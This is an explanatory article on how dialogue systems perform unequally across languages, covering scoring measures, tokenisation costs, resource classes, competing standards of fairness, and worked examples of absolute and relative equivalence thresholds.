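# Performance gaps between languages in dialogue systems: fairness, equivalence thresholds and the evidence

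## How dialogue systems are built and scored, and what makes a language low-resource

A dialogue system is software that converses with a person in text or speech. Examples include the booking assistant on a hotel's website, the voice assistant in a phone and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these systems work less well in other languages than in English. They misread more requests, get more details wrong or write poorer replies. The language gap is the difference in measured performance between two languages on the same task. Many researchers treat it as a question of fairness, since speakers of the lower-scoring language get a worse service.

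Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), from the University of Cambridge and Huawei, tried to measure the performance gap between languages in *A Systematic Study of Performance Disparities in Multilingual Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*. They trained systems on matching conversations in Arabic, English, French and Turkish, and proposed two thresholds. One compares a system with its English counterpart, and the other compares it with the best system that full training data would give in the same language. Both thresholds are built on ordinary test scores, so understanding them requires some knowledge of how a dialogue system processes a sentence and what those scores measure.

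### One booking, step by step

Task-oriented dialogue is conversation meant to complete a task, such as booking a table. Suppose a user asks for an expensive restaurant in the centre of town and the system proposes one. The user then replies, in an example from Hu and colleagues, "There will be 5 of us and 19:45 would be great."

The first step is intent detection, in which the system sorts the sentence into one of a fixed set of purposes. Here the purpose is "restaurant-inform", which means that the user is supplying details about a restaurant. Next, slot labelling picks out the words that carry those details. A slot is a named blank in the request, and the two slots here are the number of people (5) and the time of booking (19:45). Developers fix the list of slots in advance in an ontology, a structured description of the database behind the system. In *MULTI3WOZ*, the paper that introduced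 the four-language dataset, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out that users may express the database entry 13:00 as "1 pm", "1:00 pm" or "one".

Dialogue state tracking keeps an up-to-date record of what the user has asked for. After this message, the state should hold four entries: price expensive, area centre, people 5, time 19:45. Each entry is a triplet of domain, slot and value, such as (Restaurant, food, Italian) in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026). If the user then says that a friend has dropped out, the tracker has to change the 5 to a 4 and leave the other entries unchanged.

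The system can now search the database and choose an action, such as confirming the booking or asking for a missing detail. Response generation turns that action into a sentence. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the input to this step was the two preceding utterances and a short code for the action (inform, restaurant, price range expensive, area centre), and the output was a reply in ordinary language.

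### What the scores count

Intent detection is usually scored by accuracy, the percentage of messages that the system classifies correctly.

Most words in a message belong to no slot, so a system that labelled nothing would still be right about most words. Researchers therefore score slot labelling with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked values that are correct) and recall (the share of values in the message that the system found), or 2PR/(P + R). If a message contains three values and the system marks four, two of them correctly, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3, and F1 is about 0.57.

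State tracking has a strict score and a lenient one. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which the system has every detail of the user's request right. A system that has the right price, area and time but records six people instead of five scores zero for that turn. Turn accuracy, which is much the same as what other papers call slot accuracy, gives credit for each correct slot. It usually counts slots that the user never mentioned and the system correctly left empty, which raises the score considerably. *Cross-lingual Intermediate Fine-tuning improves Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) gives the example of a system with 135 possible slots, of which a typical message involves five. If the system fills three correctly and two wrongly and leaves the other 130 empty, its turn accuracy is 133 out of 135, or about 98%, while its joint goal accuracy is zero.

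The larger English state tracker of Hu and colleagues had a turn accuracy of 97.7 and a joint goal accuracy of 57.2 on the same dialogues. A gap between languages can therefore look wide on one score and trivial on the other. The survey *Do you follow me?* (2022) describes a defect in joint goal accuracy, the stricter score: one wrong value, carried forward from turn to turn, can spoil the score for the rest of the conversation. For bookings, joint goal accuracy is still arguably closer to what users care about, since a table at the right time but for the wrong number of people is of little use.

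BLEU, the common score for response generation, counts the words and short word sequences that a reply shares with a reference written by a person. If the reference is "I have booked a table for five at 19:45", the reply "I have booked a table for five people at 19:45" scores well, but "All done, see you then" scores zero, although many users would be just as happy with it. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) avoided BLEU in *M-GATE*, a test of language proficiency in 30 languages, partly because it penalises valid paraphrases. BLEU also behaves differently across languages. Turkish often puts into one word what English spreads over several, so a single wrong ending can stop a whole word from matching, and Hu and colleagues warn that BLEU is sensitive to such properties.

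### From separate parts to one model

Early customer-service bots had a separate component for each step. Developers later trained the components together, and general chatbots now do all four steps inside one large language model, with no explicit intent step, a history that *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) traces. A task bot built on such a model can still write the steps out in order. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* expresses this as a product of probabilities:

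p(S, D, A, R | H) = p(S | H) × p(A | H, S, D) × p(R | H, S, D, A)

Here H is the conversation so far, S the dialogue state, D the records from the database, A the action and R the reply. The model predicts the state, then the action, then the reply, each from everything before it. D has no factor of its own because it comes from a database lookup. A general chatbot usually generates R directly from H, so an outside evaluator can grade only the reply.

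A language model acquires these abilities in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict missing or following words across a huge body of ordinary text, which needs no labels. Developers may then fine-tune it by continuing the training on examples of the task paired with the right answers. Alternatively, they can prompt it with examples, which means putting a few solved cases into the input and leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Hu and colleagues chose fine-tuning because, when they wrote in 2023, even fairly small fine-tuned models matched or beat prompted large models at task-oriented dialogue.

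Fine-tuning requires labelled conversations, which take a lot of time and money to produce. The validation and test dialogues in *MULTI3WOZ* took over 300 hours of work per language, compared with 12 to 20 hours for the corresponding parts of XCOPA, a multilingual test of commonsense reasoning. Each utterance cost about 17 US cents to annotate, while marking the names in a sentence costs about 6 cents.

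Cross-lingual transfer is an attempt to avoid labelling dialogues in every language. A model pretrained on many languages at once may represent similar meanings in similar ways, so what it learns from labelled English dialogues may carry over to Turkish. The transfer is zero-shot if the model gets no Turkish examples of the task. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) describes the promise of this approach, which is that developers would need plain text in every language but labelled data in only some.

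### Tokenisation

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may be split into several. Developers build the tokeniser's vocabulary from a sample of text, and when that sample is mostly English, the tokeniser splits words in other languages more often than it splits English words.

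The standard measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) reports fertility of about 1.3 for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German with the tokeniser of gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model from 2025. It reports 7.5 for Hindi with the tokeniser of GPT-2, from 2019. Newer vocabularies have closed much of that gap. For example, a token of Google's Gemma 3 holds over five times as much Hindi text as one of GPT-2's. Gubler cautions against using these figures to compare languages directly, because the samples differ in content and a "word" is not the same unit in every language.

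Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, controlled for differences in content by using translations of the same sentences. On GPT-5's tokeniser, the African languages in the study had a median fertility 1.88 times that of English, and Amharic, which has its own script, reached 7.4 times. Fertility is measured in tokens per word, so these ratios still overstate the burden for languages that use fewer, longer words to say the same thing. Companies charge by the token and a model can take in only a limited number at once, so users of these languages pay more and reach the limit sooner.

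Adding training text in a language does not always improve how a tokeniser handles it. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes an English-Nepali tokeniser that produced about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word, a figure that did not change when its developers twice raised the share of Nepali in the training text. The cause was a splitting rule, inherited from GPT-2, that did not count Nepali vowel signs as letters and so broke words at every one.

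### Speakers, text and labels

Researchers call a language high-resource or low-resource according to how much digital text and labelled data it has. Joshi and colleagues sorted languages into six classes, using the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text.

| Class | Text and labelled data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
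|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none of either | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labels | Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too few labels | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Much text, fewer labels than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
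| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The counts are from 2020, but researchers still use the scheme. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) compared a revised version with the datasets and models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and found clear jumps between neighbouring classes, with still only seven languages in the top class. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a speech dataset, labels its 37 languages by these classes.

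A language can have many speakers and still be in a low resource class. Joshi and colleagues compared Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 labelled resources in the catalogues, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two resources. There is a similar mismatch in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. According to Burkert and colleagues, Tamil (85 million speakers) and Basque (750,000) each account for 0.049% of its pages, and Czech, with 10 million speakers, has a larger share than Arabic, with 370 million. The software that identifies languages probably undercounts some non-Latin scripts, perhaps including Tamil. But *FineWeb2* (2025), a separate collection of web text, also has fewer words of Tamil than of Estonian, 1.9 billion against 6.6 billion, although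 Estonian has only about a million speakers.

Estimates of how much of the web is in English differ. Common Crawl's figure is about 41% of pages, whereas OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* gives English 20% and Chinese 19%. The Common Crawl figure is probably more relevant to language models, because it describes text that developers use. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the quality of models' translations and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl.

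A single term such as "low-resource" also does not distinguish a shortage of text from a shortage of labelled data. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) argue in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that Persian's main shortage is of labelled data. Persian makes up 0.70% of Common Crawl, slightly more than Arabic, and one Persian collection holds 72.9 billion tokens. But the language lacks good labelled data for many specialist fields and for varieties other than standard Iranian Persian.

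### Intrinsic bias and adaptation bias

The distinction matters because the two shortages harm a system at different stages of its development. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Khani and colleagues (2021) separated intrinsic bias, which is already in the pretrained model, from the biases that enter when developers adapt the model to a task. Hu and colleagues applied this distinction to languages, using "intrinsic bias" for the pretrained model's unequal treatment of languages and "adaptation bias" for the unequal performance that comes from scarce task data.

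Arabic slot labelling is a case of intrinsic bias. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-R on equal numbers of Arabic and English dialogues, so Arabic had no shortage of labels. F1 was 95.1 for English and 45.2 for Arabic. Much of the gap came from the model's tokeniser. Some Arabic slot values began or ended in the middle of a token, so a system that labels whole tokens could not mark them exactly. When the researchers moved the slot borders to the nearest token borders, the same model scored 81.1 on Arabic.

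To examine adaptation bias, researchers can keep the model and languages fixed and reduce the training data. A small version of mT5, another multilingual model, averaged a joint goal accuracy of 20.7 across Arabic, French and Turkish after training on a random 5% of the dialogues in each language. When trained on all the dialogues, it scored between 47.9 and 52.9.

Languages outside such experiments often have both problems, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to trace a given harm to its source. It is still worth trying, because the remedies differ. A developer who pays for more labelled dialogues can expect better state tracking, but those dialogues won't change where the tokenizer splits an Arabic word.

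## Why unequal performance across languages is treated as a harm

Unequal performance is treated as a harm because speakers of the languages in which systems make more errors get less from the same service, for a reason they did not choose. A person's language depends largely on where and to whom they were born, so it correlates with nationality, ethnicity and income. The argument is much the same whether the gap comes from the pretrained model or from a shortage of labelled dialogues.

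There is good evidence that error rates differ systematically between languages. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) ran seven open models on 15 tests covering 63 languages, and the models mostly did well and badly on the same languages. Average scores rose with each of Joshi and colleagues' resource classes, from 0.42 in class 1 to 0.70 in class 5. The tests do not all cover the same languages, so those averages are not strictly comparable, but the order of the classes stayed the same when the researchers put the scores from each test on a common scale.

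The link with income is also fairly well documented, at least between countries. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's tokeniser split text into more pieces when a language's main country had a lower score on the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did.

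The claim that speakers get less from the service has weaker support. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that differences in error rates may reduce users' satisfaction and deprive non-English speakers of "equal opportunities", but they used automatic scores in place of a large user study. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) acknowledges that researchers often assume the link between such scores and real usefulness without testing it. The link may also be nonlinear. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, wrong bookings double, but a fall from 30% to 25% may make no difference because nobody would use either system. These studies tested models and tokenisers or counted papers, and did not survey speakers or examine usage records, so their evidence that people are worse off is indirect.

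### Wrong answers, higher costs and no service

The most obvious harm is a wrong or incomplete answer, which is a nuisance in a restaurant booking but could be dangerous in medicine. Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, took 442 medical licensing questions in English and Chinese, had GPT-4o translate them into four other languages, and gave them to four models. Compared with the originals, accuracy fell by 10.3% in Arabic, 7.2% in Bengali, 4.6% in Hindi and 0.7% in Portuguese. The researchers acknowledge that translation errors may account for some of the fall, and the models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old. Exam questions are also unlike the questions patients ask, so audits of public chatbots on health and voting measure the harm more directly.

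Even when a dialogue system answers correctly in every language, some users pay more or wait longer because their language needs more tokens. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) ran 2,000 sentences, translated into 200 languages, through 17 tokenisers. Every tokeniser needed at least four times as many tokens for some languages as for others. On GPT-4's tokeniser, Italian took 1.6 times as many tokens as English, Arabic 3 times and Shan, a language of Myanmar, 15 times. According to the paper, extra tokens raise the price, slow replies and leave less room in the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. The researchers estimated that some languages could take twice as long to process as English, a delay that might be serious in an emergency service.

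A small context window can also lower the quality of answers. The version of ChatGPT that Ahia and colleagues tested had a limit of 4,096 tokens. On a test of news summaries, most Telugu and Amharic articles left no room for even one solved example in the prompt. Such examples improved the results in most of the languages where they fit.

Ahia and colleagues concluded that people in poorer countries pay more and often get worse results, which they called "doubled unfairness". Their figures support the claim about cost better than the claim about quality. Costs were higher where human development was lower in all three tasks for which they report correlations (-0.41 to -0.60). But development correlated positively with the quality of results in fact-checking and negatively in summarisation, and in the third task the sign depended on the statistic used.

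The gap in token counts between English and other languages has narrowed a lot since 2023, though unevenly. OpenAI introduced a tokeniser with a vocabulary twice as large for GPT-4o and kept it for GPT-5. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, compared it with GPT-4's. Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English with the old tokeniser and 1.57 times as many with the new one. The ratio for Odia fell from 12.48 to 5.01, while the ratio for Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, rose slightly from 12.76 to 13.72. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured tokenisers of current models from several companies and found that the median language still needs between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English. French, which has plenty of data, needs between 1.31 and 1.58 times as many. For Khmer the figure ranges from 2.4 to 14.3, depending on the tokeniser.

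Arimbur and colleagues estimated the cost of running a hypothetical support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o. It would cost about 56,600 rupees in English, 89,100 in Hindi and 283,600 in Odia, assuming that support chats need extra tokens in the same proportion as the test sentences. The choice of model affects the cost even more than the choice of language. On Sarvam 105B, a model from an Indian company, the Odia bot would cost about 5,100 rupees, less than a tenth of the English price on GPT-4o. The researchers did not compare the quality of the answers, so switching helps only if the cheaper model is good enough.

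Long conversations can widen the price gap. Serval simulated an application that resends the whole conversation at every turn, using Google's prices for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which double once the input passes 200,000 tokens. The French conversation passed that point at turn 29, twelve turns before the English one. During those twelve turns, French cost 2.8 times as much per turn, and the total surcharge rose from 41% to 112% before falling. Serval draws no conclusion about slower replies, because the computation that grows fastest with length is only part of the total. The evidence for delays is therefore older than that for cost, and the 2023 estimate of twice the time may not hold for current models.

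The business that runs a chatbot usually pays by the token, though its users rarely do. The business may pass the cost on to users or decide not to offer a language that is expensive to serve.

Many languages have no service to measure. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models on Hugging Face for 6,003 languages and found none for 2,171 of them. Chittagonian, with about 13 million speakers, had one. A listing doesn't show that a model works, and the count can miss closed commercial chatbots that handle a language reasonably well. Still, tests that compare scores leave these languages out, so a model can look fair because nobody tested it on the languages it cannot handle.

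### What a fair result would be

People who agree that the gap is a harm may still disagree about what would be fair. The figures below are invented. The attainable score is the best that current data and methods would allow in each language.

| Language | Speakers | Attainable score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 million | 96 | 72 | 66 |
| Y | 10 million | 64 | 48 | 64 |
| Z | 10 million | 60 | 45 | 42 |

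Equal outcome means the same score in every language. Neither model achieves this, but model B comes closer, with a gap of 24 points between its best and worst languages, compared with 27 for model A. Hu and colleagues (2025) describe equal outcome as the implicit aim of much multilingual research and say that it is often hard to put into practice while languages have such unequal resources.

They prefer equal opportunity, under which each language should reach the level that present resources allow. Model A gets 75% of the attainable score in languages X, Y and Z. Model B gets 100% in Y, but only 69% in X and 70% in Z. By this standard model A is fairer, although its raw scores are further apart. The researchers estimate the attainable score from the average scores of existing models, then divide a model's score by that estimate to get its performance realisation ratio. This makes the standard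 practical, but if every developer has neglected a language, the estimate for it will be low, and a new model can meet it without serving the speakers well. Equal opportunity is useful for comparing models, but it takes the existing distribution of data as given.

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, favour choosing the model that scores highest in its worst-served language, a rule based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. The rule selects model A, which scores 45 in Z, over model B, which scores 42. It would have changed some real choices. On TyDiQA, a question-answering test, XLM-R had a higher average than MMTE (65.1 against 58.1), but it scored 31.9 in its worst language, while MMTE scored 49.9 in its own.

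This rule is also practical when a developer does not know which languages future users will speak. The model with the best minimum score is the safest choice, because it gives the best average under the least favourable mix of users. However, the rule does not account for how many people speak the worst-served language, and one faulty test set can decide the result. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking unusually low scores before applying the rule.

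Blasi and colleagues do take the number of speakers into account. Their overall score is a weighted average:

M(τ) = Σ d(l) × u(l), where d(l) = n(l)^τ / Σ n(l)^τ

Here u(l) is the system's score in language l as a share of the best possible score, n(l) is the number of speakers, and d(l) is the language's weight. The exponent τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1. If τ is 1, each speaker counts equally, and model A scores higher, 66.9 to 63.4, because it does better in the largest language. If τ is 0, each language counts equally, and model B scores higher, 57.3 to 55.0. With these numbers, the two models tie when τ is about 0.37.

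The choice of τ also affects where new work would do the most good. Using real scores, Blasi and colleagues found that counting speakers equally gave priority to languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Balancing speakers and languages favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers and poor technology. Values of τ closer to 0 favoured small languages such as Warlpiri and North Sami.

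Part of this disagreement is about who is owed fairness. Choudhury and Deshpande treat languages as the recipients, partly because existing tests are built that way. They point out that if the recipients are the users, test accuracy is the wrong measure, since speakers of some languages might gain more from a predictive keyboard than from a better score on a reasoning test. The data also don't determine which value of τ to choose. Someone who wants to help as many people as possible would set it near 1, while someone who wants small languages to survive would set it near 0.

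### Objections to calling the gap unfair

Scarce data explains much of the gap, as the rise in scores from class to class suggests, and a developer might argue that the gap is therefore not discrimination. But the amount of work on a language depends on decisions as well as on the number of its speakers. Occhini and colleagues found that Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models on Hugging Face as Igbo, with about 31 million. They link the strong position of small European languages to the European Union's support for minority languages. Across the languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models.

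Data scarcity doesn't fully explain the gaps either. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, slot labelling performed much worse in Arabic than in English even though the training dialogues matched. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenisers on the same content in different scripts and still got different token counts, which suggests that some of the inequality comes from the scripts and how computers encode them.

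Choudhury and Deshpande relate this dispute to the distinction between luck and desert. On one view, a gap is acceptable if it comes from how much work people have put into a language, but not if it comes from a grammar that happens to be unlike that of English. This seems too lenient, because speakers have little control over how much others invest in their language. The view is more convincing when applied to blame. A small company that cannot afford labelled dialogues in 40 languages has not wronged anyone by lacking them, but speakers of those languages are still worse served, and governments or larger companies may be able to help.

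Another objection is that many users can switch to English, which does remove much of the harm for those fluent in both languages. It does little for people who know only their own language, who may also have the fewest other sources of help. Occhini and colleagues cite a UNESCO figure that 40% of the world's population lacks access to education in a language they speak or understand. The figure measures access to schooling, not knowledge of English, but it suggests that many people could not easily switch. People with some English may also find it hard to describe a symptom or a legal problem in it.

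Some users keep their own language but type it in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues found that this cut the number of tokens for Hindi text by 60% with GPT-4's tokeniser. It saves no tokens with GPT-4o's, because the newer tokeniser handles Hindi's own script about as well as the Latin version.

A system could also reach equality by getting worse at English, which would help nobody. In a small example of this, Serval trained tokenisers on different mixtures of French and English text. With no French in the mixture, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English, and with 25% French it needed 1.17 times as many. As the share of French rose from 25% to 75%, French improved by only a further 2.3% while English got 3.8% worse. In the most extreme case, French needed only three-quarters as many tokens as English, mainly because the tokeniser was so bad at English.

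Test scores can mislead in the same way. Uppadhyay and colleagues note that a model that is equally weak in every language counts as perfectly fair on most measures of spread, including the Gini coefficient. In Hu and colleagues' 2025 analysis, two small, older models, mBERT and mT5-Base, scored lower than GPT-4 but more evenly across languages.

This is a good objection to equal outcome when it is the only standard. It has much less force against the worst-served-language rule, because making English worse does not raise the lowest score. Other languages can also improve without English getting worse. In the same analysis, OpenAI's models became both better and more even across languages from one generation to the next. But there can be a trade-off when model size is fixed. Choudhury and Deshpande cite findings that adding languages to a model of a given size eventually lowers its average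 score, and that training on many languages together slightly hurts performance in the largest languages. A developer then has to decide how much English performance to give up, which depends on the standard the developer accepts.

Finally, a Bengali speaker may well be better off with a mediocre chatbot than with none, and withdrawing it in the name of fairness would be perverse. Choudhury and Deshpande describe a view on which gaps are acceptable as long as every language benefits. This reasoning justifies launching the weaker service but not leaving it weak, and it depends on the service being a benefit, which is not always the case. Choudhury and Deshpande cite a finding that mBERT did worse than using no pretrained model for the 30% of languages with the least pretraining text. That model is old, but a current chatbot can still do harm if it gives a confident wrong answer to someone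 who would otherwise have asked a nurse. Ahia and colleagues recommend that companies be more open about how well their models work in different languages, which would help speakers judge when to rely on them.

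## Absolute and relative equivalence, defined and worked through

Hu and colleagues defined both thresholds with the same symbols. P is a trained system, and M(P) is its score on a chosen measure, such as accuracy. SRC is the source language, usually English, and TGT is the target language, the one a developer wants to serve. The threshold θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1.

A target-language system reaches absolute θ-equivalence if:

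M(P^TGT) ≥ θ × M(P^SRC)

Both systems are trained on a full dataset in their own language. The target-language system's score must be at least θ times the English system's score.

A system reaches relative θ-equivalence if:

M(P_few^TGT) ≥ θ × M(P^TGT)

P_few^TGT is trained on a small amount of target-language data, with or without added English data. It must score at least θ times the score of the system trained on the full data in the same language, so the comparison doesn't use the English score.

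Both conditions are ratios that differ only in the reference system. Hu and colleagues use absolute equivalence mainly to study intrinsic bias, and relative equivalence to study adaptation bias.

Hu and colleagues used 0.95 as an example value of θ to make comparison easier, and did not derive it from what users need. Changing θ can change which languages pass. In state tracking with the small mT5 model, the ratio to English was 0.88 for Turkish, 0.83 for French and 0.80 for Arabic. All three fail at a θ of 0.95, only Turkish passes at 0.85, and all three pass at 0.80. The ratio is therefore more informative than whether a language passes.

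The word "equivalence" is also slightly misleading, because the condition has no upper limit. The small Turkish response generator scored 24.2 BLEU, against 20.8 for English, so it passes with a ratio of 1.16. If Turkish were the source language, the English generator would fail with a ratio of 0.86.

### Equal and parallel data

The definitions assume that the two full datasets are equal in size and quality and cover the same conversations and kinds of information. *MULTI3WOZ* meets this condition fairly well, with 9,160 matching dialogues in each of its four languages.

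Unless the training data is matched, the ratio reflects differences in that data as well as how well the model handles each language. For example, the small Arabic state tracker had a joint goal accuracy of 47.9 after training on all the Arabic dialogues. The English tracker scored 59.8 when trained on all the English dialogues and 39.8 when trained on 5% of them. The ratio is 0.80 against the full English system and 1.20 against the 5% system, which would make Arabic look better served than English.

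The test items must also match across languages. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles in English and Korean. For eight puzzle types, such as Sudoku, the same program generated the puzzles in both languages, and only the wording differed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 49.5 on these in English and 44.5 in Korean, a ratio of 0.90. On ciphers, it scored 74.3 in English and 5.7 in Korean, a ratio of 0.08. But the Korean cipher requires the model to take syllable blocks apart and rebuild them, which the English one does not. The low score shows a real weakness in handling Korean script, but it does not isolate the effect of asking the same question in another language, and *NOLLI* excluded ciphers from its equivalence test.

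Few languages have a dataset like *MULTI3WOZ*, which especially limits the use of relative equivalence. A developer with 400 dialogues in a new language cannot calculate the ratio, because the full-data system does not exist, and can only guess it from languages in which researchers have trained both systems.

### How the two ratios combine

The English intent detector built on the large XLM-R model had an accuracy of 93.2. With θ at 0.95, a system in another language must reach 0.95 × 93.2, or about 88.5. The French detector scored 89.2, so it passes.

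In state tracking, the English score is 59.8, so the threshold for absolute equivalence is 0.95 × 59.8, or 56.8. The Arabic tracker scored 47.9, almost nine points too low. Relative equivalence uses the Arabic score as the reference, so the threshold is 0.95 × 47.9, or 45.5. An Arabic tracker trained on half the dialogues scored 45.6 and just passes.

Neither definition compares this half-data tracker with English, but the comparison follows from the two ratios, because the full-data Arabic score cancels:

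M(P_few^TGT) / M(P^SRC) = [M(P_few^TGT) / M(P^TGT)] × [M(P^TGT) / M(P^SRC)]

The ratio to English is the relative ratio times the absolute ratio. For the half-data Arabic tracker, this is 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.76. A developer who reported only relative 0.95-equivalence would be right, but an Arabic speaker would still be using a tracker that scores about three-quarters as high as the English one.

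By the same rule, a small-data system reaches 95% of the English score when its relative ratio is 0.95 divided by the absolute ratio. For Arabic state tracking, this is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The small-data system would have to outscore the full-data system by about 19%, so collecting more dialogues of the same kind is unlikely to be enough, and the developer probably needs a better model.

Small shortfalls that each pass a 0.95 threshold can combine into one that fails it. If a language only just reaches absolute 0.95-equivalence, and a small-data system for that language only just reaches relative 0.95-equivalence, the small-data system has 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, of the English score. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, describe a similar problem in medical research called "biocreep", in which drug B is not much worse than drug A, and drug C is not much worse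 than B, but C may be much worse than A. For this reason, Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, advises researchers to choose the standard of comparison conservatively. For language gaps, the corresponding precaution is to publish the ratio to English alongside the relative ratio.

The Arabic tracker trained on half the dialogues scores 14.2 points below English. Training on all the dialogues recovers 2.3 of those points and leaves a gap of 11.9. More labelling could therefore remove only a small part of the gap.

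### Accuracy, errors and points

A ratio of 0.95 can mean a large increase in errors. The English intent detector gets 6.8% of messages wrong. A system that only just passes, at 88.5, gets about 11.5% wrong, which is 69% more. The French detector passes with 59% more errors than the English one.

If E is the English error rate and S = 1 − E is the English accuracy, a system at the bar has an error rate of 1 − θS. Dividing this by E gives:

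error rate at the bar / English error rate = 1 + (1 − θ) × S/E

S/E grows quickly as the English system approaches a perfect score, so the threshold allows the largest relative increase in errors where the English system performs best.

| English score | Lowest passing score (θ = 0.95) | Gap allowed, in points | Errors in English | Errors at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0 | 94.1 | 4.9 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
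| 93.2 | 88.5 | 4.7 | 6.8% | 11.5% |
| 59.8 | 56.8 | 3.0 | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| 20.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 80.0% | 81.0% |

Applying the same tolerance to error rates instead of accuracy can reverse the result. If the English error rate of 6.8% must be at least 0.95 times the target language's, the target language's error rate can be no higher than 6.8/0.95, or about 7.2%. The Arabic, French and Turkish intent detectors had error rates of 7.3%, 10.8% and 7.8%, so all three fail this test even though they pass the one based on accuracy.

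A difference in points avoids this inconsistency, because a system whose accuracy is four points lower has an error rate four points higher. It is also easier to interpret, because a four-point gap means that the French detector misclassifies 40 more messages in every thousand than the English one. It is probably the more useful figure for a developer deciding whether to launch a service.

Differences can also mislead when scores are low. A five-point gap is modest if English scores 95, but if English scores 10, the other system succeeds only half as often. Differences cannot be compared across measures with different scales either, since five points of BLEU is not equivalent to five points of accuracy. Hu and colleagues used ratios to put four tasks on one scale, but equal ratios on BLEU and accuracy still do not mean equal losses.

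The choice affects which models count as equivalent across languages. Choi and colleagues decided in advance to treat English and Korean as equivalent if scores on the matched puzzles differed by no more than 10 points. All 12 models that scored above 3% overall met this standard, with gaps between -2.7 and 5.0 points. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 49.5 in English and 44.5 in Korean, would fail absolute 0.95-equivalence. Llama 4 Maverick would also fail, with scores of 20.6 in English and 18.9 in Korean, because the ratio is 0.92 even though the gap is only 1.7 points.

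Medical trials have a similar mismatch between absolute and relative tolerances. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found that about half of its 114 trials set their tolerance as a difference in percentages. The average was 8 percentage points, which corresponded to a median relative change of 20%. Readers can make either comparison if researchers publish both scores, but they can't calculate the absolute difference from a ratio alone.

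### Scores with a high floor

With the same systems and dialogues, the Arabic state tracker that fails on joint goal accuracy passes easily on turn accuracy, scoring 96.9 against 97.9 for English (a ratio of 0.99). It also narrowly passes on slot F1, scoring 89.4 against 93.5 (a ratio of 0.96).

Part of the explanation is that turn accuracy gives credit for unmentioned slots. *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) calculates that a system that predicted nothing would score about 81% on MultiWOZ 2.1, an English dataset with 30 slots. *MULTI3WOZ* grew out of a later version of MultiWOZ, so its floor is probably similar. If it is also 81%, the Arabic tracker scored 15.9 points above the floor and the English one 16.9. The ratio then falls from 0.99 to 0.94, just below the threshold.

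A much weaker system could also pass. An Arabic tracker trained on only 6% of the dialogues had a turn accuracy of 94.3, above the threshold of 93.0 set by the full English system, but its joint goal accuracy was 26.1, less than half the English score.

Small differences per slot also compound when a system has to get every slot right. If errors were independent, a tracker with 97.9% accuracy on each of 30 slots would get the whole state right in 0.979^30, or 53%, of turns. At 96.9% per slot, the figure would be 39%. A one-point gap per slot would become a 14-point gap per turn, and the ratio would fall from 0.99 to 0.74. The actual joint scores, 59.8 and 47.9, were higher, which suggests that errors tend to cluster in the same turns, but the ratio still fell to 0.80.

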